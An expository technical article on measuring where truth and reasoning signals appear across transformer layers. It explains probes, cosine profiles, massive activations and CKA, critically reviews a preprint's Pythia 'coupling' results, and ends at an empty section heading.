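# Where reasoning and truthfulness signals appear across the layers of transformer language models

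## Layers, hidden states and the output projection

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model has a stack of layers, six in the smallest models discussed here and nearly a hundred in some large ones, and each layer revises a long vector of numbers for every token. Researchers can stop the computation after any layer and inspect these vectors. They have done this to study where in the stack a model represents the truth of a statement, and where it answers a question that takes more than one step.

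Researchers first asked after which layer they could find a signal for truth or reasoning, and whether the answer carried over from one model to another. A newer question is why the vectors produced by the last few layers often look different from those just before them. In the single-author preprint *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) proposes that this happens in some small models because the final matrix, which turns the last vector into scores for words, is too narrow to express reasoning and truthfulness at the same time.

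### One token's path through Pythia-1B

The research group EleutherAI built Pythia, a family of open models, for studies of this kind. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The one-billion-parameter model matters most for Amin's argument. Its model card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B*, lists the number of layers, the width and the number of attention heads. The other figures below come from Hugging Face's *pythia-1b-deduped / config.json*, the configuration file of a model with the same hyperparameters but deduplicated training text.

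| Part of Pythia-1B | Size |
|---|---|
| Layers | 16 |
| Vector for one token (the model's width) | 2,048 numbers |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 |
| Inner width of each MLP | 8,192 |
| Vocabulary | 50,304 entries |
| Embedding matrix | 50,304 × 2,048 |
| Output projection | 50,304 × 2,048 |

To process the last token of the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first looks up the row for "is" in the embedding matrix. This row of 2,048 numbers is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The vector contains no information about France yet, since it would be the same in any sentence containing "is".

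Each layer then makes two additions. The attention part computes a weight for the current token and for every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. This is how something about "France" can reach the position of "is". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it expands the vector to 8,192 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, maps the result back to 2,048 and adds that too. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, the update is

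$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

In the standard design, the MLP takes its input from the stream after the attention output has been added. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design step by step. In Pythia, attention and the MLP both take the same input, $h_{\ell-1}$. The sum has the same form in both designs. A *hidden state* is the value of the stream at one layer and one token position, so this single token has 17 hidden states in Pythia-1B: the embedding and one after each layer.

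After layer 16 the model normalises the vector. It subtracts the mean of the 2,048 entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. This can change the angle between two vectors, so a "last-layer" comparison may give different results depending on whether a researcher reads the vectors before or after normalisation.

Next comes the *output projection*, which other authors call the unembedding or the LM head. It has one row of 2,048 weights for each vocabulary entry, and the score of a token is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. The softmax function exponentiates all 50,304 scores and divides each by their total, which gives the probabilities of the next token:

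$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{16})\big).$$

If all has gone well, " Paris" comes out near the top.

The output projection matrix is narrow on its input side, since it computes 50,304 scores from only 2,048 numbers. Theorists call the resulting limit on the possible next-token distributions the softmax bottleneck. The matrix still holds about 103 million weights, as does the embedding matrix. Because Pythia does not use one matrix for both jobs, the two together account for a fifth of the model's parameters.

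### What the additive structure implies for depth

This way of describing transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). They worked mainly with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, but the additive structure they emphasized comes from the architecture, so it also holds for large models. The residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and all earlier layer outputs, so whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

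This complicates the search for the layer where a model "represents truth". If layer 5 adds a signal and nothing removes it, the signal will still be readable at layer 12, even if the layers in between don't use it. So a signal can be readable at a layer that neither computed it nor uses it.

All hidden states have the same width, so the output projection can be applied to any of them, not only the last. Multiplying any residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token (*KnowledgeDebugger*, 2026). This method, called the logit lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped early. In the middle layers, the prediction is usually nonsense. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested the logit lens on eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. Its top-scoring token matched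 the model's final prediction in roughly 1% of cases in the early layers, 3–10% in the long middle stretch and 30–50% in the last stretch, which covered about a fifth of the depth on average. When they first passed the hidden state through a linear correction trained for that layer, the match rate was already around 30% after layer 1.

This suggests that much of the prediction is present early, in a form that the output projection cannot yet use, and that the last layers convert it. If so, those layers could look unusual for reasons unrelated to truth or reasoning. However, part of the 30% figure may come from the trained linear map itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that an embedding and an unembedding with no layers between them can learn which token tends to follow which, and a trained linear map placed after layer 1 can presumably do some of the same.

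### The measuring tools

Models differ in their number of layers, and larger models don't always have more. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, while Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24. Researchers therefore often use *relative depth*, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 8 of Pythia-1B and layer 12 of Pythia-410M both have a relative depth of 0.5, but this does not show that they perform similar functions.

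The most common way to compare two hidden states is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, regardless of their lengths. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is about 0.71. In 2,048 dimensions, two randomly drawn vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.02. Hidden states are not random draws, however. Nearly all prompts share a large common component, which can push the cosine between unrelated prompts above 0.9.

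A *contrast pair* is two prompts that ideally differ only in the property under study, such as "The city of Lyon is in France" and "The city of Lyon is in Peru" for truth. Subtracting the average hidden state of the false prompts from that of the true ones gives a direction that may represent truth or, equally, something that correlates with truth in those sentences, such as how often the two names occur together in ordinary text.

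A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on hidden states. For Pythia-1B, it has 2,048 weights and an offset. It might take the layer 8 hidden state at the end of a statement and output "true" whenever the weighted sum plus the offset is positive. If the probe does well on statements outside its training set, the hidden states contain information about whether a statement is true in linear form, but the model may not use that information.

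A *steering vector* tests more directly whether a model uses a direction in its hidden states. The researcher adds the vector to the residual stream while the model generates text and checks whether the output changes. Amin, for instance, added a truth direction after layer 6 of Pythia-410M's 24 layers (relative depth 0.25). Steering has the opposite weakness to probing, because adding a direction can change the output even if the model's hidden states never move along that direction without steering.

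### What "truthfulness" and "reasoning" stand for

Researchers using these tools must define truth themselves through their choice of prompts and labels, and those choices differ a good deal.

Many probing studies use labelled statements like the Lyon example. The label depends only on the statement, so it is the same for every model. The model processes a sentence somebody else wrote and need not assert it. Other studies label the model's own answers as right or wrong, so the labels can differ between models. For example, a large model may correctly name the capital of Australia when a small one does not. A probe trained on such labels could succeed by detecting how hard the question is or how uncertain the model is, which is useful to know but different from whether a statement is true.

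TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions on which many people hold false beliefs, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. In the MC1 version, which Amin uses, each question comes with several answers, exactly one of which is correct, and the model scores a point if it gives that answer the highest probability. A model can fail because it accurately reproduces popular misconceptions from its training text. The score measures the model's output, so it could be low even if the model's middle layers separate true from false statements well.

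"Reasoning" is perhaps the looser of the two terms. Amin uses HellaSwag as a proxy for it, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short description of an everyday situation. This takes some common sense, but choosing a likely continuation is also very close to what every language model is trained to do, and many people would hesitate to call it reasoning. Arithmetic is a stricter target because the answer to 47 + 38 follows from a calculation. Multi-hop questions, which the case study *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) examines, require the model to combine facts. To name the capital of the country where Mozart was born, for example, it must get from Mozart to Austria and from Austria to Vienna. Researchers can then look for the layer where the intermediate step, Austria, appears.

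So two papers can report different depths for "truth" without disagreeing, because one may have located the layer where a sentence's truth becomes readable and the other the layer where the model's confidence in its own answer does. The same ambiguity can occur within a single paper. Amin uses "coupling" between reasoning and truthfulness for two different measures. *Benchmark coupling* is the change in TruthfulQA score per unit change in HellaSwag score from one model size to the next. Between the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter OLMo models, HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points while TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%, so the coupling is zero. *Per-layer coupling* is the cosine, at one layer of one model, between the mean hidden state of 16 reasoning prompts and that of 16 truthfulness prompts. Any link between the two measures has to be shown with evidence, since they share only a name.

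### Three phenomena called compression

Much of the confusion about the last layers comes from the word "compression", which covers at least three separate observations.

Amin attributes a fall in per-layer coupling at the end of the stack, here called the *final-layer coupling drop*, to the output projection. In Pythia-1B he reports a cosine between the two mean vectors of 0.960 in the early layers, 0.911 in the late ones and 0.814 at the last. The angle between the means is therefore about 24 degrees in the late layers and a little over 35 degrees at the final one. But he describes these as vectors of the model's width, one per transformer layer, so the output projection has not yet acted on them. The drop doesn't directly measure what that matrix does, though it could be a sign that the last layer is preparing its output for it.

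*Geometric compression* means that a set of hidden states comes to occupy fewer directions. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measure it with an entropy. They stack the hidden states into a matrix $Z$, compute the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, divide these by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and take $S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. The exponential of $S$ is one form of *effective rank* and acts as a count of directions. It equals 100 for states spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions and 1 for states on a single line. In Pythia-410M, the entropy across the tokens of a prompt dips sharply in the middle of the network. This dip cannot by itself explain an effect at the last layer.

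The third observation, *layer redundancy*, comes from comparing a layer's output with its input. If the cosine between them is close to 1, the layer has barely changed the vector's direction. For example, if a layer adds an update at right angles to the residual stream and one fifth as long, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+0.04}$, or about 0.98. Such a layer is a natural candidate for removal, although a small update may still determine the next token.

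These measures can move independently, and the first two would normally move in opposite directions. If the last layer squeezed all hidden states towards a single line, the reasoning mean and the truthfulness mean would both end up near that line, and their cosine, already at 0.911, would rise towards 1. Amin's cosine falls instead, so the two vectors have become less alike. A loss of dimensions could cause this only if the lost directions were mainly ones that the two means shared, and the cosine alone cannot show whether they were.

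## How contrast prompts and cosine similarity produce a depth profile

To make a depth profile, a researcher writes two sets of prompts, runs every prompt through the model once and saves the hidden state after each layer. She then reduces the vectors at each layer to a single number, such as a cosine similarity, and plots it against relative depth. A few choices in this procedure can change the shape of the curve, and papers do not always report them.

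The choice of token position can affect the depth profile. A 20-token prompt produces 340 hidden states in Pythia-1B. A researcher can keep only those of the last token, which may contain information from the whole prompt, or average over all tokens. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compared two positions in three models of seven or eight billion parameters, using passages that all ended in a full stop. It measured how many directions the hidden states occupied at each layer. For the full stops, this number rose and fell in the early layers and then levelled off. For the tokens three places earlier, which differed from passage to passage, the curve was broader and often had several peaks.

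The way hidden states are recorded can also distort the profile. Some hidden states in Google's Gemma-3 models exceed the range of the common 16-bit number format and become infinities, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Recording in 32-bit is therefore safer. A sudden change at the end of the curve may appear only because the software normalised only the last hidden state.

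### Class means, difference directions and contrast-consistent search

The simplest comparison uses the average hidden state of each class. Write $h_\ell(x)$ for the hidden state of prompt $x$ after layer $\ell$, at the chosen position. With $n$ reasoning prompts $r_i$ and $n$ truthfulness prompts $t_i$, the profile is

$$C_\ell = \cos\!\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i h_\ell(r_i),\ \tfrac1n\sum_i h_\ell(t_i)\Big).$$

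This is Amin's per-layer coupling, with $n = 16$. He doesn't state which token position he used. A high value means that the two kinds of prompt put the model into similar states on average. It is hard to infer from this whether two capabilities help or hinder each other, because the formula doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones or good reasoning from bad.

A difference-in-means direction does make that distinction. For matched pairs of $x_i^+$ with the property and $x_i^-$ without it, the formula is

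$$d_\ell = \tfrac1n\sum_i \big(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\big).$$

Marks and Tegmark introduced this method for true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and called it mass-mean probing. It is still used alongside trained classifiers, for example in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). To relate truth to reasoning, a researcher would build a direction for each and plot $\cos(d_\ell^{\text{truth}}, d_\ell^{\text{reasoning}})$ at each layer $\ell$. A positive value would mean that going from false to true moves the hidden state in roughly the same direction as going from bad reasoning to good, and a negative value would be some evidence of conflict.

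Contrast pairs are harder to find for reasoning than for truth. "The city of Lyon is in France" has an obvious false partner, but the right partner for a reasoning prompt is less clear. It could be an invalid argument on the same topic, or a question with the same answer that takes one step fewer, and these would probably give different directions. Amin uses a difference-in-means direction for truth when he steers the model, but not for his profiles.

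Contrast-consistent search (CCS) also needs pairs, but no labels. In this method, from Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, the researcher completes every statement once with "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$), as in "Cats are mammals. Yes." She then trains a linear probe to give each version a score between 0 and 1,

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top \tilde h_\ell(x) + b\big),$$

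where $\tilde h$ is the normalised hidden state and $\sigma$ maps any number into that range. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, write the loss for one pair as

$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises pairs of scores near 0.5. It adds 0.25 to the loss for scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. After training, the score of a statement is $\tfrac12\big(p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\big)$. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so the method finds a direction without determining which end of it means "true".

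To produce a depth profile, a researcher trains a separate probe at each layer and plots each probe's accuracy by layer. Sadiekh and colleagues did this for 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, using harmful and harmless statements instead of false and true ones.

The normalisation in CCS removes the most obvious difference within a pair, the wording "Yes" or "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. If every question came with somebody's opinion on it, agreement with that person would flip between the two versions as reliably as truth does, and CCS might find agreement instead of truth.

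### What a shared component does to the cosine

The raw means of the first formula have a more basic problem. Write the reasoning mean as $m + a$ and the truthfulness mean as $m + b$, where $m$ is the shared component and $a$ and $b$ are specific to each class. If $a$ and $b$ both have length 1 and are at right angles to $m$, the cosine is

$$\cos(m+a,\ m+b) = \frac{|m|^2 + a\cdot b}{|m|^2 + 1}.$$

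| Length of $m$ | Relation of $a$ to $b$ | Cosine of the raw means |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | identical | 1.00 |
| 3 | at right angles | 0.90 |
| 3 | exactly opposed | 0.80 |
| 2 | at right angles | 0.80 |

With $|m| = 3$, the cosine can only vary between 0.80 and 1.00, whatever the angle between $a$ and $b$. Even directly opposite class signals would produce a cosine that looks like strong agreement. In the last row, the signals are at right angles, as in the second row, but the shorter $m$ lowers the cosine from 0.90 to 0.80, the same value that opposite signals give when $|m| = 3$. A layer could also produce this drop by lengthening $a$ and $b$ by half and leaving $m$ unchanged, because only the ratio of the lengths matters.

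The final-layer coupling drop in Pythia-1B, from 0.911 to 0.814, is about this size. If the specific parts were at right angles throughout, a fall in $m$ from 3.2 to 2.1 times their length would be enough to produce it. This may not be what happened, but the raw cosine cannot rule it out.

Averaging over more prompts also raises the cosine. Suppose each prompt's own part is as long as $m$ and unrelated to that of any other prompt. Two single prompts then have a cosine of 0.5. With 16 prompts per class, the individual parts mostly cancel, so their average is a quarter as long, and the cosine between the two class means rises to $16/17$, or about 0.94. A cosine above 0.9 between two class means may therefore provide little information about truth or reasoning.

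### Where the shared component comes from

Hidden states usually point in similar directions, within a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured it as the average cosine similarity between random words from different sentences, which would be 0 if all directions were equally common. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. In BERT, which also has 12 layers, the average was much higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last. Random words alone can therefore produce a profile that rises in the last layers of one model and falls in those of another.

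Often only a few dimensions cause this. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, could calculate each dimension's contribution. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, another 12-layer model, a single dimension out of 768 contributed over 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, the top dimension had a mean of 180, while the rest averaged close to zero with a standard deviation below 1. They also removed the top three dimensions from GPT-2's last layer and recomputed all the cosines. The new values explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones, so the removal largely changed which pairs looked most alike. But setting these dimensions to zero hardly changed GPT-2's predictions.

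Larger models have an even more extreme version. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found hidden-state entries thousands of times larger than the typical entry. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These activations occur in only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32, and then diminish.

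The values of these massive activations barely depend on the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their average over 100 passages, the model performed as well as before, but setting them to zero destroyed its performance. The GPT-2 result seems to conflict with this because that test covered only the last four layers, while this one intervened where the activations first appear and many later layers still depend on them. Later work ties their onset to very small parts of the network. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's vector becomes highly consistent across inputs at one particular layer. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a single entry in the input to one MLP controls whether the activations emerge.

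How these huge values disappear matters more for the last layers of a profile. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama and Qwen models, counting attention and the MLP as separate blocks. One or two early blocks add the values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and one or a few late blocks add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. The cancelling block is number 62 of 64 in Llama 2 7B and number 64, the last layer's MLP, in Llama 3 8B.

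In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) also found such a spike in the 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models. In Pythia-410M it begins at layer 5 whatever the input. Across the models they studied, the first token's vector is over a thousand times longer than the others in the middle layers. By the end it is less than ten times longer, mostly because the other vectors grow.

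This single vector also accounts for much of the geometric compression that Skean and colleagues observed across the tokens of a prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the leading direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length, where $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. When $M$ is 99 times $R$, that is at least 99%, however varied the other tokens are. When they removed the MLP's contribution to the first token at the layer where the spike emerges in LLaMA3-8B, the entropy in the middle layers stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

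For a profile of class means, the effect depends on which token positions are used. Suppose two 15-token prompts have the same first-token vector, and all their other tokens have vectors of length 1 at right angles to it and to each other. The cosine between the two token averages is above 0.9999 when the first vector is 1,000 times longer than the rest, but $25/(25+14)$, or 0.64, when it is only 5 times longer. Real tokens are not at right angles to one another, so the actual fall would be smaller, but the cosine would fall at the end of the stack for any two sets of prompts. A profile built from last tokens avoids this effect, unless the last token is one of those that carry the spike, as a full stop in LLaMA2-7B may be.

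### Repairs and their costs

The obvious fix is centring, which means estimating $m$ and subtracting it from every hidden state before taking the cosine. The estimate has to come from other text. If the researcher centres on her own two classes, she subtracts $(u+v)/2$ from their means $u$ and $v$, which leaves $(u-v)/2$ and $(v-u)/2$. These have a cosine of −1 at every layer and for every pair of classes. She therefore needs a large and varied sample of hidden states from the same layer and token position, and the result will depend somewhat on which text she samples.

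Centring (subtracting the mean) is not always enough. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by checking how well the resulting cosines matched human judgements of word similarity. Centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary enormously from word to word. Removing the leading principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Standardising, which subtracts the mean and also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, worked best overall. Comparing the ranks of the entries instead of their values helped in all layers, though often less than standardising did.

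Standardising also changed the shape of the profile. Without it, the last layers seemed much worse than the middle ones at representing word similarity, and earlier researchers had concluded that these layers become specialised for the training task. With it, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones or better, so the late decline came from the measure, at least for this property. However, standardising gives a dimension with hardly any variation, which may contain only noise, as much weight as any other.

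Whitening goes further and rescales every direction, not only every dimension, so that all have equal variance and no two are correlated. For a model as wide as Pythia-1B, this requires a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries. The matrix can be inverted only with more than 2,048 hidden states, so 32 prompts are far too few.

Matched pairs avoid the estimation problem because subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels $m$. The drawback is mostly the labour involved, and any systematic difference within the pairs remains after subtraction. Sadiekh and colleagues checked for this in pairs that differ by the word "not" by replacing that word with the meaningless string "ttt". If a probe scores equally well on the altered sentences, it was presumably responding to the extra word and not to the negation. In models whose internal scores had separated the statements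 consistently, the replacement made the scores worse, as expected if the probe was responding to negation.

Some researchers prefer centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. It asks whether two sets of hidden states have the same pattern of similarities among the prompts. Stack the hidden states of $n$ prompts as the rows of a matrix $X$, and those of the same prompts at another layer or in another model as $Y$. In the notation of *RL's Razor* (2025), with the centring matrix $H = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$,

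$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K \bar L)}{\lVert \bar K\rVert_F\,\lVert \bar L\rVert_F},\qquad \bar K = H X X^\top H,\quad \bar L = H Y Y^\top H .$$

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a vector common to all prompts doesn't affect it because the matrices are centred.

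CKA, however, doesn't fit the question about truth and reasoning well. Each row of $X$ has to correspond to the same row of $Y$, but nothing pairs the fifth reasoning prompt with the fifth truthfulness prompt. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) also notes that CKA is unaffected by rotations and reflections. Reversing the sign of every hidden state is one such transformation, so two exactly opposite representations would score a perfect 1.

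CKA is also badly inflated when there are few prompts. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions, it is roughly $d/(d+n)$. With 16 prompts and 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.99, and the researcher would need over 18,000 prompts to bring it down to 0.1. Unbiased versions exist, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is about this problem.

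The remaining controls leave the measure alone and change the prompts or the model.

| Control | What it tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of one class, compared with the originals | How high the cosine goes when the property stays the same | The paraphrases must also vary in length and format |
| Random prompts, as many per set as in the real classes | How much of the cosine any two sets share at that layer | The answer depends on the text sampled |
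| The same words in shuffled order | Whether the profile depends on meaning or only on vocabulary | Shuffled text is unlike the training data |
| The same model with untrained weights | Whether the architecture alone produces the curve | It cannot separate truth from anything else learned in training |
| Resampling of the prompts | Whether a dip is larger than the variation between prompts | It covers only prompts like those in the set |

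The random baseline probably takes the least computation of these and is the most informative for a raw cosine. Ethayarajh subtracts it at each layer. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of one word looks nearly identical, but if random words average 0.99 at that layer, the two uses are less similar than random words typically are. Subtraction would remove the false drop in the example above, since the baseline would fall from 0.90 to 0.80 along with the measured value. It would not put layers on a common scale, because exactly opposed signals would come out at −0.10 when $|m|$ is 3 and at −0.20 when it is 2.

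To get a confidence interval, the researcher draws 16 prompts with replacement from each class, recomputes the whole curve, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. To support a claim about a drop between two layers, she should use the interval for the difference, because the same prompts produce both values and their errors are correlated. Amin gives no intervals for his profiles. Even a narrow interval would apply only to new prompts of the same kind. If all 16 truthfulness prompts are about health, resampling them cannot show what the profile would be for prompts about geography.

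### Prompt length, topic and format

With so few prompts, any accidental difference between the classes ends up in the means. If the reasoning set consists of arithmetic problems ending in "=" and the truthfulness set consists of medical statements that break off after "is", the specific parts $a$ and $b$ will reflect differences in subject matter, last token and length, along with whatever the model represents about reasoning and truth. Averaging does not remove these accidental differences, because every prompt in a class shares the same features.

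Such differences can also vary with depth, which makes them hard to tell from a real result. In the early layers, the hidden state of the last token still mostly reflects which token it is, so prompts ending in "=" would be separated from prompts ending in "is". In the late layers, the hidden state depends more on what the model is about to predict. Haim and McNamee measured how the distance between two passages' hidden states correlated with the difference between the model's next-token predictions for them. For passages that ended in the same token, the correlation rose gradually with depth. So if one class leads to a number and the other to a word, their mean hidden states should move apart in the last layers even if the model has no conflict between reasoning and truthfulness.

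Prompt length matters most when the researcher averages over tokens. In the 15-token example, where the first vector was 5 times as long as the others, the cosine was 0.64. For 50-token prompts it would be 0.34, because the shared vector is a smaller part of the average. Prompt format can determine where the spike is. In Mistral-7B the massive activations are at the first full stop, but *House of Cards* (2024) shows that they move to the start-of-text token if the prompt begins with one. Two studies of the same model with the same sentences could therefore get different profiles if only one added that token.

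Haim and McNamee controlled for several of these. They ran sets of 1,000 passages, one with 15 tokens per passage and another with 500 to 600. They repeated every run with the words shuffled, and always kept a full stop as the last token. They also ran the short passages through untrained models, whose curves had a different shape. A comparable design for truth and reasoning would cross the two factors, using true and false statements and sound and unsound arguments on every topic, all of similar length and with the same last token.

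## Cosine profiles of reasoning and truthfulness prompts by model family

Amin applied the simplest of these measures, the cosine between raw class means, to 40 models from nine families: Pythia and GPT-Neo from EleutherAI, OPT from Meta, the multilingual BLOOM, Phi from Microsoft, Gemma from Google, Mistral, and two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. For each model, he computed the coupling at each layer from 16 reasoning and 16 truthfulness prompts. He uses the results to explain a pattern in benchmark scores, which is the paper's main claim.

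### The pattern in the benchmark scores

Across the eight Pythia models, HellaSwag scores rise with size while TruthfulQA scores fall, and the correlation between the two is −0.989. Amin calls this an "alignment tax", meaning that models become less truthful as they get better at reasoning. He collected scores for 63 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from 16 families, and he reports that the relationship between the two scores changes from negative to positive at a size that depends on the family. This size is 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, 1.3 billion for GPT-Neo, 1.7 billion for BLOOM, 3.5 billion for Pythia and 7 billion for Falcon. Phi and Qwen3, whose developers selected the training data more carefully, have no negative phase at any size he tested. He attributes the negative phase to a narrow output projection, because he finds that reasoning and truthfulness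 are compatible inside small models.

The correlation of −0.989 mostly reflects the fall in TruthfulQA scores across Pythia. HellaSwag improves steadily with model size, so any score that steadily falls with size will have a correlation with it close to −1. Amin credits earlier researchers with finding that truthfulness scores can follow a U-shaped curve, falling with size and then recovering. One plausible reason is that a model learns popular misconceptions before it learns to reject them. Amin also finds that HellaSwag stays positively coupled with other benchmarks, such as the science questions in ARC, at nearly every size. Something peculiar to TruthfulQA would explain this at least as well as a general lack of room at the output.

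The critical size for Pythia is also uncertain. *The Hidden Alignment Transition in Language Model Scaling* (Amin, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion. The correlation of −0.989 includes the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which should already be in the positive phase. A straight line accounts for about 98% of the variance in the scores, so any recovery in these two models must be slight. The paper's accompanying dashboard gives a formula for Pythia's benchmark coupling, $0.629\,\log_{10} N - 5.886$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The formula crosses zero at about 2.3 billion, but the text next to it gives 3.5 billion. The dashboard also reports a correlation of only −0.53 for models from different families below the critical size.

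Amin used scores from OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, to set the one free constant in his formula for the boundary between the phases. OLMo's benchmark coupling is exactly zero at one billion parameters, where the formula places the change. Amin presents this as independent confirmation, but OLMo would have been on the boundary whatever its scores were. OPT, BLOOM and Cerebras provide a better test. The formula gives the right sign for 15 of the 18 steps between consecutive sizes in these families, though a fair assessment would also need the success rate of a simple guess, such as "always positive".

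### The Pythia profiles

The values in this table come from the second of the preprint's two versions. Amin fitted a straight line to each model's profile and reported the slope per layer. Because the models have different numbers of layers, the last column converts each slope into the change from the first layer to the last.

| Model | Layers | Slope per layer | Change along the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
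| Pythia-70M | 6 | +0.018 | +0.09 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | +0.004 | +0.04 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | −0.0005 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | −0.005 | −0.08 |

In the two smallest models, the average reasoning state and the average truthfulness state become more alike with depth. The trend is nearly flat in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-1B the states become less alike, with the cosine falling from 0.960 in the early layers to 0.911 in the late layers and 0.814 at the last layer. The cosine also declines in the models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, but more mildly. In every model with at least 410 million parameters, the cosine at the last layer is between about 0.81 and 0.84. Amin calls this drop at the last layer "output-projection compression" and counts it as evidence for a bottleneck at the output.

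A fitted slope is a poor summary of a curve that drops suddenly at the end, because the last point influences the line more than points in the middle do. If the first 23 layers of Pythia-410M had the same cosine and the last was 0.05 lower, the fitted slope would be −0.0005, which is the reported value. The change from a rising profile in Pythia-160M to a slightly falling one in Pythia-410M could therefore come entirely from one layer. In Pythia-1B, however, a last-layer drop of 0.1 would account for a slope of only −0.002, so much of the decline must come from earlier layers, as the fall from 0.960 to 0.911 also suggests.

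Amin places the transition in the cosine profiles between 410 million and one billion parameters, but the transition in Pythia's benchmark scores at 3.5 billion. He describes the change in the profiles as monotonic, yet the decline is steepest in Pythia-1B and weaker in the larger models. Pythia-1B also has fewer layers than the models immediately below and above it in size. Amin acknowledges that this partly explains another anomaly in the model, a dip in the size of its gradients. He argues that the number of layers cannot explain its benchmark coupling of −0.64, because OLMo-1B also has 16 layers but a coupling of zero. He offers no such control for the profile. Pythia-1.4B would be a good one, since it has the same width as Pythia-1B but more layers.

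The final-layer drop also occurs in models that, according to Amin, have no bottleneck. He argues that the output projection reduces coupling only near the critical size and increases it in Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B. But the last-layer cosine is about as low in those two models as in Pythia-1B, and it is no higher in Pythia-12B, whose hidden states are two and a half times as wide as Pythia-1B's. If a narrow output projection caused the drop, the drop should shrink as models get wider. A cause common to most transformers, such as the way the last layers prepare hidden states for prediction, would better explain the Pythia values.

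### Other families and the weakening in large models

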